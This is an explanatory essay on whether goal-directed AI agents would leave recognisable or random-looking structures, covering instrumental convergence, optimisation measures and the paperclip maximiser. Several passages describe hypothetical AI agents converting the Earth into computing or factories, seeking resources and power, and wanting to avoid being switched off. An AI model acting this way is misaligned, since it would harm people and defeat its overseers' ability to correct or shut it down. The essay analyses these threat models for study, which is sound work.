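# Would goal-directed agents build recognisable structures or leave random-looking results?

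## The question and the ideas it needs

A goal-directed agent, such as a person planning a journey, chooses actions because it expects them to bring about particular outcomes. For about twenty-five years, people who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have asked what a very capable agent would do if nobody could stop it. Part of that question is what the agent would leave behind if it could rearrange matter on a large scale. The results might be factories, power lines and computers, which a human visitor could have predicted or would at least recognise as manufactured. They might also look like random clutter to anyone who did not share the agent's purpose.

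Suppose two planets start out the same. Meteorites, volcanoes and weather rework the surface of one, and an agent whose purpose nobody knows reworks the other. Could a visitor tell which was which, and could anyone have predicted what the visitor would find? Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from about 2016 in an online reference work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, answers the first question with a confident yes. In its example, a traveller on a distant planet finds a structure of giant metal pipes, crossed here and there by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. The traveller has no idea what it does but still concludes that somebody built it. Pipes and cables are good ways to move matter and energy, which an agent would need to do for almost any large project, whereas a mineral formation has no comparable reason to take that shape.

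Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software maker, doesn't find this so easy. In the Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he discusses a start-up's plan to send tiny spacecraft to discover alien intelligence and bring its technology home, and calls it "fundamentally philosophically confused".

### Agents and their goals

Theorists model an agent of unknown purpose using a few parts. The central one is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, defines an intelligent agent as one that perceives and affects its environment in ways that raise this number. Since an agent can rarely be sure what its actions will lead to, it multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each plan, and picks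 the plan with the highest total.

The standard example is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its utility function is the number of paperclips. Suppose it can either make 1,000 clips today for certain, or spend the day building a factory that has an even chance of working and would then make a million. The factory's expected output is 500,000 clips, so the agent builds it, even though its utility function gives no value to the factory itself.

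Paperclips are this agent's final goal, which means it wants them for their own sake. The factory is an instrumental goal, which the agent wants because it helps to reach a final goal. The agent doesn't have to be fond of factories. Arbital gives the example of airline passengers, who all bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere. We don't need to suppose that they enjoy buying tickets.

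The paperclip goal is deliberately silly. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Its other examples are a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi for ever. If the argument is right, an observer cannot work out what an agent wants from how clever it is, and the agent on the second planet could have almost any goal.

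In a companion story, which writers usually credit to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the machine has the more respectable goal of proving a mathematical conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and therefore how the prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. In Turner's version, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the machine turns the entire Earth into computing resources, because more computing raises its probability of success. Menezes names the Riemann hypothesis and has the machine convert the whole solar system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already described that larger version in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), as the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe".

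The credit to Minsky is doubtful. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. Minsky (1984) did express the general worry, without the mathematics, in a version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. He wrote that people who leave "the choice of means" to a machine run a risk, and that the risk grows with the range of methods they leave open to it.

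On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. But the thought experiment never depended on the problem being so hard that solving it would require dismantling a planet. It concerns an agent with one final goal and nothing in its utility function that counts against using more resources. Yudkowsky allowed that the gain from converting the whole solar system might be extremely small, but an agent that placed no value on the solar system as it stands would convert it anyway.

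*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that scenarios like the paperclip maximiser treat an agent as a single optimiser with one overriding goal that determines all its others, whereas a truly intelligent agent would have to be flexible and opportunistic. Bostrom had conceded something similar about people in 2003, when he wrote that humans might not have a top goal at all. This is a fair objection to the paperclip maximiser as a portrait of a real mind, but a weaker one to the broader notion of a goal-directed agent, which requires only that a system choose actions for their expected outcomes. A system with a dozen conflicting goals can still do that, though probably less consistently than the paperclip maximiser.

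### Predictable, orderly, recognisable

Someone who calls the second planet "random" could mean that it is unpredictable, disorderly or unrecognisable. A result is predictable if someone can foresee it, in some stated respect, before it happens. It is orderly if someone can describe it much more briefly than by listing every part; otherwise it is random-looking. It is recognisable if an observer can identify it as made for some purpose, even without knowing the purpose. People confuse these properties without noticing, but even in ordinary cases a result can have one without another.

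A salt crystal is about as orderly as matter gets, yet it forms without an agent. Its sodium and chlorine atoms alternate in three directions, and that pattern, together with the spacing and the size of the crystal, gives the position of nearly every atom in it. A visitor who took order as the mark of an agent would therefore mistake natural salt deposits for the work of one.

An encrypted file poses the opposite problem. Someone made it deliberately, but if the encryption is good, an outsider cannot tell its bits from random ones.

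Anyone can predict that a strong chess engine will beat a beginner, but, as Arbital notes of IBM's Deep Blue, predicting the engine's moves would require playing as well as it does.

An observer can also suspect a purpose before finding any order. In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, stars begin to flicker, some bright and some dim, with no apparent pattern in their positions. Most people take this for a binary message. The more careful thinkers refuse to call it that, but they notice that it seems to focus on Earth. They grant that something like intelligence is probably behind it, and warn that this still leaves a wide range of possibilities.

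### Order and entropy in a string of bits

"Describable briefly" sounds vague, but computer scientists can make it exact. Here are two strings of sixteen bits:

0101010101010101

0110100010111010

The instruction "write 01 eight times" reproduces the first string. For the second, no obvious instruction is shorter than copying it out. This difference hardly matters at sixteen bits. At a million bits, a string of the first kind still needs only one line of instructions, while a patternless one would fill a book of about 500 pages. A string is compressible if it can be rebuilt from a description shorter than the string.

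Most strings cannot be compressed much, because a description is itself a string of bits and there are far fewer short strings than long ones. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. Coin tosses will therefore almost never produce a long string with a short description. On a real planet, however, chance can produce ordered structures such as salt crystals, because the laws of physics favour some arrangements over others.

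Entropy measures how many detailed arrangements fit a coarse description. For example, the coarse description could be the number of 1s in a sixteen-bit string. One string has no 1s, while 12,870 have eight. Entropy is the logarithm of that count. Measured in bits, it is zero for "no 1s" and about 13.7 for "eight 1s", because 2 to the power of 13.7 is about 12,870. Physicists do the same calculation with atoms in place of bits and with quantities such as temperature and pressure as the coarse description. High entropy means disorder, since there are vastly more ways to arrange a given set of atoms as gravel than as a working refinery.

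The two measures can give conflicting results for the same object. Both strings above contain eight 1s, so they have the same entropy under that coarse description, even though only one is orderly. Entropy depends on the coarse description an observer chooses, while compressibility depends on the particular string.

A file can also be compressible and still look random. Suppose the encrypted file contains one sentence repeated a million times. Somebody with the key could describe it in a line by giving the sentence, the number of repetitions and the key. That short description exists whether or not anyone knows it, but a visitor without the key has no practical way to find it, so the file looks random to them. For the question about the two planets, only descriptions that an observer could actually find count.

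### Actions, means and end states

Someone who wants to predict an agent has to choose whether to predict its individual actions, its means or its end state. The means are the machines, stores and other structures it builds along the way. The end state is the arrangement of the world it is ultimately aiming at.

The end of a chess game seems easy to predict because everybody knows the players' goal. When an agent's goal is unknown, its means may be easier to predict than its end state. Arbital compares an agent that makes diamonds with one that makes paperclips. Their end states might have almost nothing in common; for example, a diamond need not contain any iron. But the best way to carry energy to the diamond factory is probably also the best way to carry it to the paperclip factory. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will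 pursue many of the same instrumental goals.

Some writers have already made forecasts of this kind. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, a paperclip maximiser turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Later retellings describe a planet of paperclips, but Bostrom's forecast is about the means of making them. Karl von Wendt, in an online essay called *Prediction*, thinks building factories would be a mistake. He argues that an agent clever enough to overcome human resistance would want to convert nearly all the matter in the reachable universe, which would require much better technology. He therefore expects it to turn the Earth into a giant computer first, whatever its final goal. Both writers think the means are foreseeable, but they disagree about what those means would be.

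The goal also affects how much of the landscape consists of means rather than ends. Minsky's machine is meant to produce a proof, which fits in a computer file, so a visitor to its solar system would see almost nothing but the means of finding it. The paperclip maximiser's product is made of matter, as are its factories, so late enough in the process it would have reason to melt the factories down for clips. What a visitor saw there would therefore depend on when they arrived.

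The distinction matters for goals that sound harmless. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) considers an AI whose goal is to have vast numbers of microscopic pictures of smiling humans. The pictures would hurt nobody, but the best way to get enough of them might be to dismantle large parts of the Earth. An AI that only wants to tamper with its own reward signal might do the same, if it would do better by surviving for a very long time or by running many fast copies of itself. A person who inspected only the end state would judge both goals safe.

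### Why the answer matters

The answer determines whether people who study catastrophic risk from AI can say anything in advance about what an uncontrolled system would do to the world. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) agrees with Vinge that nobody can reliably predict what would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. But he also takes up an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that certain aspects of such an AI's behaviour are predictable almost independently of its final goals.

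Bostrom's 2012 paper gives three ways to predict what an AI will do. If its designers manage to give it the goal they chose, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they create it directly from a human template, by copying a brain in fine detail, it may keep human motives. Without either, we can still ask what instrumental reasons an agent would have under a wide range of final goals. The designers of an AI that people had lost control of would quite possibly have failed to give it the goal they chose, and today's systems are not copies of anyone's brain, so predictions about such an AI would rest mainly on shared instrumental reasons. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, call the theory built on these reasons "pretty much only game in town" for making decent guesses about what an advanced AI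 would want.

If that argument fails, forecasts of a planet covered in computers or factories lose their main support. People could still be in danger, because without knowing what an uncontrolled AI would build, we can't assume it would leave room for them.

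## How optimisation narrows outcomes, and when the target is orderly

A pile of timber can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and very few of them are houses. A builder moves the timber into one of those few arrangements, and would have done the same with almost any other pile. Optimisation is this kind of steering into a small set of states. Any agent that is good at getting what it wants does it, so we can predict that a capable agent will leave its planet in an unusual state. Whether that state is also orderly depends on the agent's goal.

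### Measuring how small the target was

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on this. Take the agent's ranking of all possible outcomes, count those that rank at least as high as the one it got, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the logarithm:

bits of optimisation = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Twenty coins in a row have 1,048,576 possible arrangements. Suppose an agent wants as many heads as possible. If it gets twenty, only one arrangement is at least as good, and the formula gives 20 bits. If it gets nineteen, 21 arrangements are at least as good, which gives 15.6 bits. Ten heads give 0.8 bits, and tossing the coins at random would do about as well. Each extra bit means that the target, the set of outcomes at least as good, is half the size. An outcome that chance would produce once in a trillion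 tries measures about 40 bits. Yudkowsky remarks that it would take far more than a trillion random reshufflings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

A measure of optimisation should reflect how improbable the result would be without an optimiser. Counting every arrangement equally makes sense for coins but usually not for matter, because the laws of physics make some arrangements more likely than others. A salt crystal would score very high if we counted all positions of the sodium and chlorine atoms equally, but its score is close to zero when we weight them by how likely they are to form as seawater dries.

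A high number of bits is evidence that an optimiser was at work, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that we also have to consider how capable the optimiser would have been. If we know that any optimiser in the area would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against one, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. This seems right, and it applies to planets too. If an agent could have rebuilt a continent, a slightly convenient arrangement of boulders is poor evidence that it was there.

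There is no standard measure of optimisation. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott reviewed several candidates and asked whether a mathematical theory could make optimisation precise, as Claude Shannon's theory did for information by showing how to measure it in bits.

### Systems that recover from interference

Yudkowsky's formula applies to a finished result, while Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) looks at how the process responds to interference. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting points towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even if it is disturbed along the way.

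His simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If you overwrite the guess in the computer's memory halfway through, the program continues from the new number and arrives at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result. Similarly, if someone takes down a wall at night, a team of builders will put it back up the next day. By contrast, if you move one billiard ball while they are all bouncing around, they will probably come to rest in quite different places.

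Flint needs the recovery condition to rule out cases like the bottle cap, which Daniel Filan had raised as a problem for definitions of optimisation. A cap keeps water molecules in a small set of positions inside the bottle. But a molecule already outside has no tendency to go back in, so by Flint's definition the bottle and its cap are not an optimising system.

A tree counts as something that steers into a small target, because it will grow back towards full size if a branch is cut off, or even if the trunk is cut through at the base. But a tree doesn't choose actions for their expected outcomes, so finding something that steers into a small target doesn't necessarily mean finding a goal-directed agent. The tree also shows that a loose prediction can still be useful. Its target is the set of all full-grown shapes, and the branches can fork in many places, so we can predict a full-grown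 tree without being able to predict the position of any particular twig.

All these systems need power. Flint concedes that if you sealed any of them in a chamber, its power source would run down and everything inside would eventually decay into a uniform gas. His definition therefore holds for a limited time, or for as long as energy arrives from outside.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

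If a system reliably reaches its target from many starting points, you can predict where it will end up without following each step. Yudkowsky's example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) is a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to predict either player's next move. For both players, he could only guess the best move he could find himself, but he still expects Kasparov to win. He compares this with a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

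Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a character much more intelligent than himself. As an agent gets better at something, we become less able to predict its exact actions but more confident of their result.

The article makes this apparent paradox precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue and have no idea which of its 20 legal moves it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using your probabilities. On any given turn your forecasts for the two players are the same, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the best explanation is that the move is stronger than you realised, whereas a strange move from RandomBlue is probably a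 blunder. The effect disappears in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where a person can already work out the best play.

A reader of a LessWrong repost of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but everybody can predict that many tosses will come out close to half heads, and presumably the coin isn't an intelligent optimiser. He is right that unpredictable steps with a predictable result are not enough to show that anything is optimising. But the coin and a car driven to the airport differ on the bits measure, because their targets differ in size. Nearly all long sequences of tosses are close to half heads, whereas very few of the routes a car could take through a city end at the departures entrance.

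The chess argument depends on knowing the player's goal. Yudkowsky writes that the outcome is predictable "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". A brilliant player whose purpose nobody knows might want to win, to lose as quickly as possible, or to leave the white pawns in some particular pattern. Its skill makes it likely that the final position will suit it, but that doesn't help us forecast the end of the game if we have no idea which position it wants. Likewise, the chess argument lets us predict the end state of the agent on the second planet only if we already know that agent's goal.

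### Two targets for twenty coins

Return to the row of coins and suppose there are two agents. The first wants all heads. The second wants the coins to match this pattern, which it has chosen in advance and keeps secret:

HTTHTHHHTTHTHTTTHHTH

Both succeed in hitting a target of one arrangement in 1,048,576, which is 20 bits of optimisation by Yudkowsky's measure. A visitor would find only the first result orderly, so the amount of optimisation doesn't determine whether the result looks orderly. A stronger optimiser with the second kind of goal would produce a longer random-looking string.

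*Measuring Optimization Power* raises much the same puzzle with 30 coin flips that show no apparent pattern. How do you know that a mind didn't want exactly that string? Yudkowsky answers that you should posit a mind only if describing what it wants and how powerful it is lets you describe your observations more briefly overall. The secret pattern fails this test because specifying the goal takes as many bits as knowing it would save, and the claim that there is an agent adds more. A visitor who sees the coins once therefore has no reason to suppose that anyone arranged them.

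The visitor can do better by interfering. If they scramble the coins and find the same pattern the next morning, they don't have to describe it again, which saves 20 bits each time the pattern returns. Flint's recovery test therefore works even on a target that looks like noise, as long as the agent is still around to restore it.

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, 2021) shows mathematically that optimising something is equivalent to making it compressible, which seems to contradict the coin example. The result starts from the fact that an efficient code gives short codewords to common things and long ones to rare things. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". In an ideal code, an outcome with probability P gets a codeword of −log₂ P bits.

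Wentworth turns a utility function U into a set of probabilities by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility:

P(x) = 2^U(x) ÷ Z

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. (There is always such a constant if the number of possible outcomes is finite.) The codeword for outcome x then has this length:

−log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − U(x)

Z doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the plan with the highest expected utility also gives the world the shortest expected description in one particular code. Any agent that maximises expected utility is, in effect, trying to make the world easy to describe in that code.

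For the agent that wants heads, let U be the number of heads. Its code treats each coin as having a two-thirds chance of being heads. All tails takes 31.7 bits to write down, and each coin turned to heads saves one bit, so all heads takes 11.7 bits. For the second agent, let U be the number of coins that match its secret pattern. In its code, the secret pattern takes 11.7 bits and all heads, which matches the pattern in ten places, takes 21.7.

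There is no contradiction, because each agent makes the coins compressible in a code built from its own goal, and someone who doesn't know the goal doesn't have that code. Wentworth's theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that optimisers leave the world orderly.

Wentworth also splits the expected length into the entropy of the outcome, or how noisy it is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the actual probabilities of the outcomes are from those in the agent's code. If the agent can't physically reduce the total entropy, it can only shrink the second part, so it does best by making the world look as much as possible like a typical sample from its code. For some goals, that sample would still contain a good deal of noise.

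### Goals without any pattern

The secret pattern was one arbitrary target. In the extreme case, an agent's utility function assigns every possible arrangement an independent random value. HTTHT and HTTHH might then have very different values even though they differ in only one coin.

We drew the values in a way that treats every arrangement alike, so each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The favourite is therefore a uniformly random arrangement, and a long random string almost never has a short description. If this agent arranged a million coins exactly as it wanted, the result would look like a million random tosses.

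On a real planet, however, the second law of thermodynamics would constrain such an agent, because total entropy never falls in a closed system. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a switch in an unknown position. Forcing the switch to "on" removes one bit of uncertainty, so at least one bit of entropy must go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. This doesn't matter to an agent that cares about the switch and not the photon. But if the agent had patternless preferences about every detail of the world, it would have nowhere harmless to put the entropy, and Yudkowsky concludes that optimisation would be futile.

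An agent that achieves its goal must therefore be indifferent to a large part of the world. However orderly its goal, the end state would contain both the things it cared about, arranged as it wanted, and the disorder it had pushed into everything else. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would leave a great many paperclips and a lot of faint, patternless heat.

### Why a uniform goal produces tiles

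Now take a goal with a little structure. Divide the agent's territory into n equal regions, and suppose it scores the contents of each region by the same rule f and adds up the scores:

U = f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₙ)

Here s₁ is the arrangement of matter in the first region, s₂ the arrangement in the second, and so on. Suppose also that the agent can arrange the matter in each region in any way without affecting the others.

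If a single arrangement, s*, scores highest, then the world with the highest total score has s* in every region. Changing any other arrangement to s* would raise the total without lowering the score of any other region. The agent's territory is therefore one pattern repeated n times, like a tiled floor.

The rule f doesn't have to be simple. With coins, let each region be a block of four. There are 16 possible blocks, and we can give each a random score, just as we gave random values to whole arrangements before. Say that THHT comes out on top. The best arrangement of twenty coins is then

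THHT THHT THHT THHT THHT

and the best arrangement of a million coins is THHT 250,000 times. The scores are as arbitrary as ever. But the agent applies the same arbitrary scores everywhere, and this is enough to make the result orderly.

The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms. If each region held a million atoms and had the same mix of elements, the agent's territory would hold about 10^44 copies of a single design. That design might take millions of bits to describe and might mean nothing to us. Yudkowsky calls such things "molecular squiggles". But someone who had seen one squiggle could describe the whole planet by adding "and so on everywhere". From a distance, the planet might well look like a mineral such as salt.

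### What breaks the tiling

The derivation needs every one of its assumptions, and real goals could violate any of them.

The agent may value different things in different places. If it has one rule for the surface and another for the interior, it will make two kinds of tile, and the result is still easy to describe. If each region has its own random rule, the result is random again, even though the sum the agent maximises can have a simple mathematical form.

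An agent may value variety. Suppose it has sixteen blocks of four coins and wants as many different blocks as possible. It will make each of the sixteen possible heads-tails patterns once. It can order these blocks in about 21 trillion equally good ways, and its goal doesn't favour the tidy ones. Ties cause the same kind of disorder even in ordinary tilings. If two tiles share the top score, each region can hold either, and the choice may depend on what happened to be nearby.

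Regions can also affect one another. An agent that wants every coin to differ from its neighbours will produce an alternating row or, on a square grid, a checkerboard. On a triangular grid it can't fully succeed, because two of any three coins that all touch must match. The number of arrangements that come equally close grows enormously with the size of the grid, and most look irregular. Some rules about neighbours can even force a pattern that never repeats, as with the tiles that the mathematician Roger Penrose designed in the 1970s. Regions can also share limited supplies. A diamond maker can't fill every region with diamond, because most of the Earth's atoms aren't carbon.

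Finally, the agent may soon have all it wants. If its utility stops rising after a thousand paperclips, it has no preference about the rest of the planet, which might stay as it was or fill up with machinery for guarding the clips. Similarly, the final goal of Minsky's theorem-proving machine is a single file, so we can't use the tiling argument to predict what the solar system around it would look like.

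I expect most realistic goals to break at least one assumption, so a planet of identical squiggles is best treated as the result in the special case where all the assumptions hold. It still shows that an alien or arbitrary goal need not lead to a random-looking result.

### Any behaviour maximises something

All of this assumes that a capable agent has a meaningful utility function. One reason people give for this assumption is coherence arguments. They show that an agent whose choices can't be described by consistent utilities and probabilities will sometimes pick a strategy when another would never do worse and would sometimes do better. A very intelligent agent would presumably notice this and stop.

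Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepts the theorems but shows that we can predict very little about what an agent will do from them. For any behaviour, we can write down the rule that produces it and define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the rule prescribes in its current situation, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets the top score at every step, so it maximises this function. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind, and so does the planet with the volcanoes if the function gives 1 to whatever the volcanoes did.

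Ronny Fernandez replied in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) that we should ask whether treating a system as a maximiser is the *best* way to predict it. A computer program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" again and again. A program could also do so by modelling the entire world, working out the consequences of every possible movement, and selecting the ones that maximise a function chosen to favour twitching, but it would be far longer and predict no better. Most of us, however, would predict a chess program better by asking what a player who wanted to win would do than by computing its code by hand. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as pursuing a goal.

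Shah thought this proved too much as an argument about danger. Commenting on Fernandez's post, he observed that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, and that this is no reason to fear a takeover by laptops. His objection weakens the version of the test that depends on what a particular observer finds convenient. It is less effective against the version based on the shortest program, though in practice nobody knows how to find that program for a complicated system.

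Shah is right that "it maximises a utility function" rules out nothing until someone says what kind of function it is. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) takes up his observation and argues that there is still a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. But AI Impacts agrees elsewhere that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness. Even if the pressure is real, the claim that a future AI would care about how the world turns out needs separate support, such as the fact that developers train their systems to get results. The tiling derivation needs further support, because it assumes that the agent has preferences about how matter is arranged and that these preferences are the same from place to place.

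### Averaged over every goal

Another mathematical objection is that optimisers shouldn't be able to narrow outcomes at all. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no method of searching by trial does better than any other, including picking at random, when averaged over all possible objectives.

For example, suppose three closed boxes each contain either a prize or nothing, which makes eight possibilities. A searcher may open two boxes. It finds at least one prize in six of the eight cases, whichever two it opens and however it uses the contents of the first to choose the second. When all eight cases are equally likely, the contents of one box carry no information about the contents of another, so looking in the first box cannot help the searcher choose the second.

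Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a formal measure of an agent's intelligence, based on its interactions with environments. Bill Hibbard (2008) adapted the measure to a finite setting, proved that a no-free-lunch theorem held there, and took this as a reason to look for a less abstract measure.

The theorems are correct, but they average over all objectives, and almost all of these resemble the random utility function above, with no connection between one arrangement's value and another's. Even 300 coins have about 2 × 10^90 arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical agent could store a separate value for each. If an oracle supplied the values on request, an agent that checked a trillion arrangements and kept the best could expect about 40 bits of optimisation out of a possible 300, and no search method could do better with the same number of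 checks.

By contrast, suppose an agent assigns each coin separate values for heads and tails. Its goal fits in a list of 600 numbers, and it can achieve all 300 bits by going through the list once. Any goal that a real agent can hold in memory and make progress on must have some such structure. Real goals are therefore a tiny and very unrepresentative sample of all possible functions, so the no-free-lunch average has little bearing on them.

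### How simple would an AI's goals be?

A goal has to fit inside the agent, which limits how complicated the goal can be. An AI model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Specifying an arbitrary arrangement of the Earth's atoms would take about 10^50 bits, even at one bit per atom. So the model can't store an arbitrary position for every atom. It has to work from a rule that is tiny compared with that full description, unless it copies details from things it finds in the world.

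If the rule picks out a single best arrangement, that arrangement always has a short description, "whatever scores highest by this rule", so strictly speaking it is compressible. But the rule could still scramble the result. For example, an agent might want the planet's matter to spell out an encrypted file, which would look random to anyone without the key. I know of no reason why anybody would build an AI with such a goal, or why training would produce one. Still, the example shows that a compact goal alone doesn't guarantee a result that an observer would find orderly.

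Bostrom argued in his 2012 paper that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with anything like human values. That was a natural view when people expected programmers to write the goal by hand. Today's developers adjust a model's parameters until its behaviour scores well, and they have no reliable way to tell what goals, if any, the model has ended up with. This training process fits better with the flexible, opportunistic agents of *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* than with a single-minded sand counter. A preference for variety is also more plausible in these models because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

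Messy preferences don't by themselves prevent a tiling, however. Suppose an agent has a thousand different likes and dislikes, each of which applies in the same way to every region, and it adds them up. The sum also applies in the same way to every region, so the earlier derivation still holds, and the agent fills its territory with whichever tile is the best compromise. The result is more varied if the likes have diminishing returns, so that the millionth diamond matters less than the first. An agent that felt this way about both diamonds and paperclips would make some of each. I think the look of an AI's planet would depend less on how many preferences it has than on their shape, especially whether it keeps wanting more of the same thing.

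Neither side of this dispute can tell us what the tile or the mixture would be. But Fernandez thought something else might be predictable even for arbitrary goals. In his reply to Shah, he imagined wanting the world to match one extremely specific description, with no pattern that anyone else could see. He wrote that he would want more computing power to predict the results of his actions. He would also want an accurate picture of his surroundings and to make sure that nobody switched him off too early. Mathematicians have since proved theorems along these lines about agents with randomly chosen utility functions.

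## Why different goals call for the same means

The traveller on Arbital's distant planet could tell that somebody had built the pipes and cables, because almost any large project has to move matter and energy, and few designs do this well. A rigid tube will carry liquid a long way, but most other shapes made from the same metal would carry nothing. Builders with completely different goals will therefore tend to make tubes, so the traveller doesn't need to know what the builders wanted.

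In *Recognizing Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave an earlier version of the example and explained why a builder would choose metal. Metal is hard and keeps its shape. If an agent wants the same thing tomorrow as today, the best way of getting it may stay the same, so a machine that doesn't change is useful. Yudkowsky's machine also has gears, which carry mechanical force from where it is produced to where it is needed. An agent would want them if one big plant could produce force with fewer resources than many small ones. Most randomly shaped wheels would jam or fly apart when they turned against each other, so only a small fraction of possible shapes mesh. The traveller can therefore tell that something selected these shapes to mesh, without knowing what the gears drive.

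Yudkowsky restricts the argument to goals with some regularity over time and space. An agent whose goal changed at random from moment to moment would have no use for a pipe, because it would want something else before the pipe was finished. This restriction excludes the patternless utility functions that lead to random-looking end states. But pipes require much less regularity than the tiles did. An agent can value variety, or want different things in different places, and a pipe will still be worth laying if the goal lasts long enough for the pipe's benefits to exceed the effort of laying it.

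One reader warned Yudkowsky that he was very close to the watchmaker argument, which infers a divine designer from the intricacy of living things. Another pointed out that evolution, an unintelligent process, has already produced meshing gears and electrical conductors on Earth. This weakens the inference from optimisation to a planner, but not the earlier inference from pipes to optimisation.

Even planners with different goals would share means only up to a point. A diamond maker and a paperclip maker could use the same kind of power station and even mine the same ore, since the mineral siderite contains both carbon and iron. After that, their equipment would differ, because one has to crystallise carbon and the other has to bend wire. A visitor following the cables from the power station would probably find machinery increasingly specific to its owner's goal.

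### What counts as convergent

Arbital gives a semi-formal definition of convergence. It treats utility functions as computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, each of which takes a description of an outcome and returns a number. It excludes programs that take too long to run or that give a realistic agent no workable way to search for good plans. A class of plans, such as "move matter and energy efficiently", is convergent if, for at least 90 per cent of the remaining programs, it contains the best plan that an agent with that utility function could find.

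The 90 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and nobody can do the count. Arbital requires only that the figure look right intuitively, so the definition clarifies the claim without supplying evidence for it. The length limit of a thousand bits is about 125 characters of plain text, far too little to list a patternless arrangement of a million coins, so the definition excludes most of the goals that would produce random-looking results on a large scale. It probably also excludes any goal as complicated as an ordinary person's. An AI model with a trillion parameters could hold a goal billions of times longer than the limit, so extending the claim from short programs to such a model requires a further argument.

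A convergence claim describes what agents do by default, so it has exceptions. An agent that wants paperclips made without superconductors won't use superconductors. Somebody who treasures a particular oak tree won't cut it down, even if the timber would serve many other goals.

A useful plan is also easy to mistake for the best one. In Arbital's example, buying a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is more useful than doing nothing if you want to get there, but buying a $400 ticket from somebody else is better. Similarly, showing that blast furnaces would help with most goals isn't enough to show that they are convergent. We also have to believe that nothing else would help more, and nobody can list every alternative that a much more capable agent might think of.

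A plan that people can think of sets a minimum for what we should expect an agent to achieve. Suppose a paperclip maximiser with no opposition could make 10^55 clips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reached. We should then expect it to make at least 10^55 clips, even if it uses a method that nobody has imagined.

Agents may also reject even the best means to one goal because they have other goals. Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him with many things he wants, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it.

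### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

The general idea goes back to Steve Omohundro, the computer scientist whose argument Tegmark took up. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, is a transcript of his 2008 presentation of the paper. His example was a robot that cares only about chess. It would try to acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), because having more of them helps with almost any goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that the robot would want money for chess books and tutors, which would give it a motive to rob banks.

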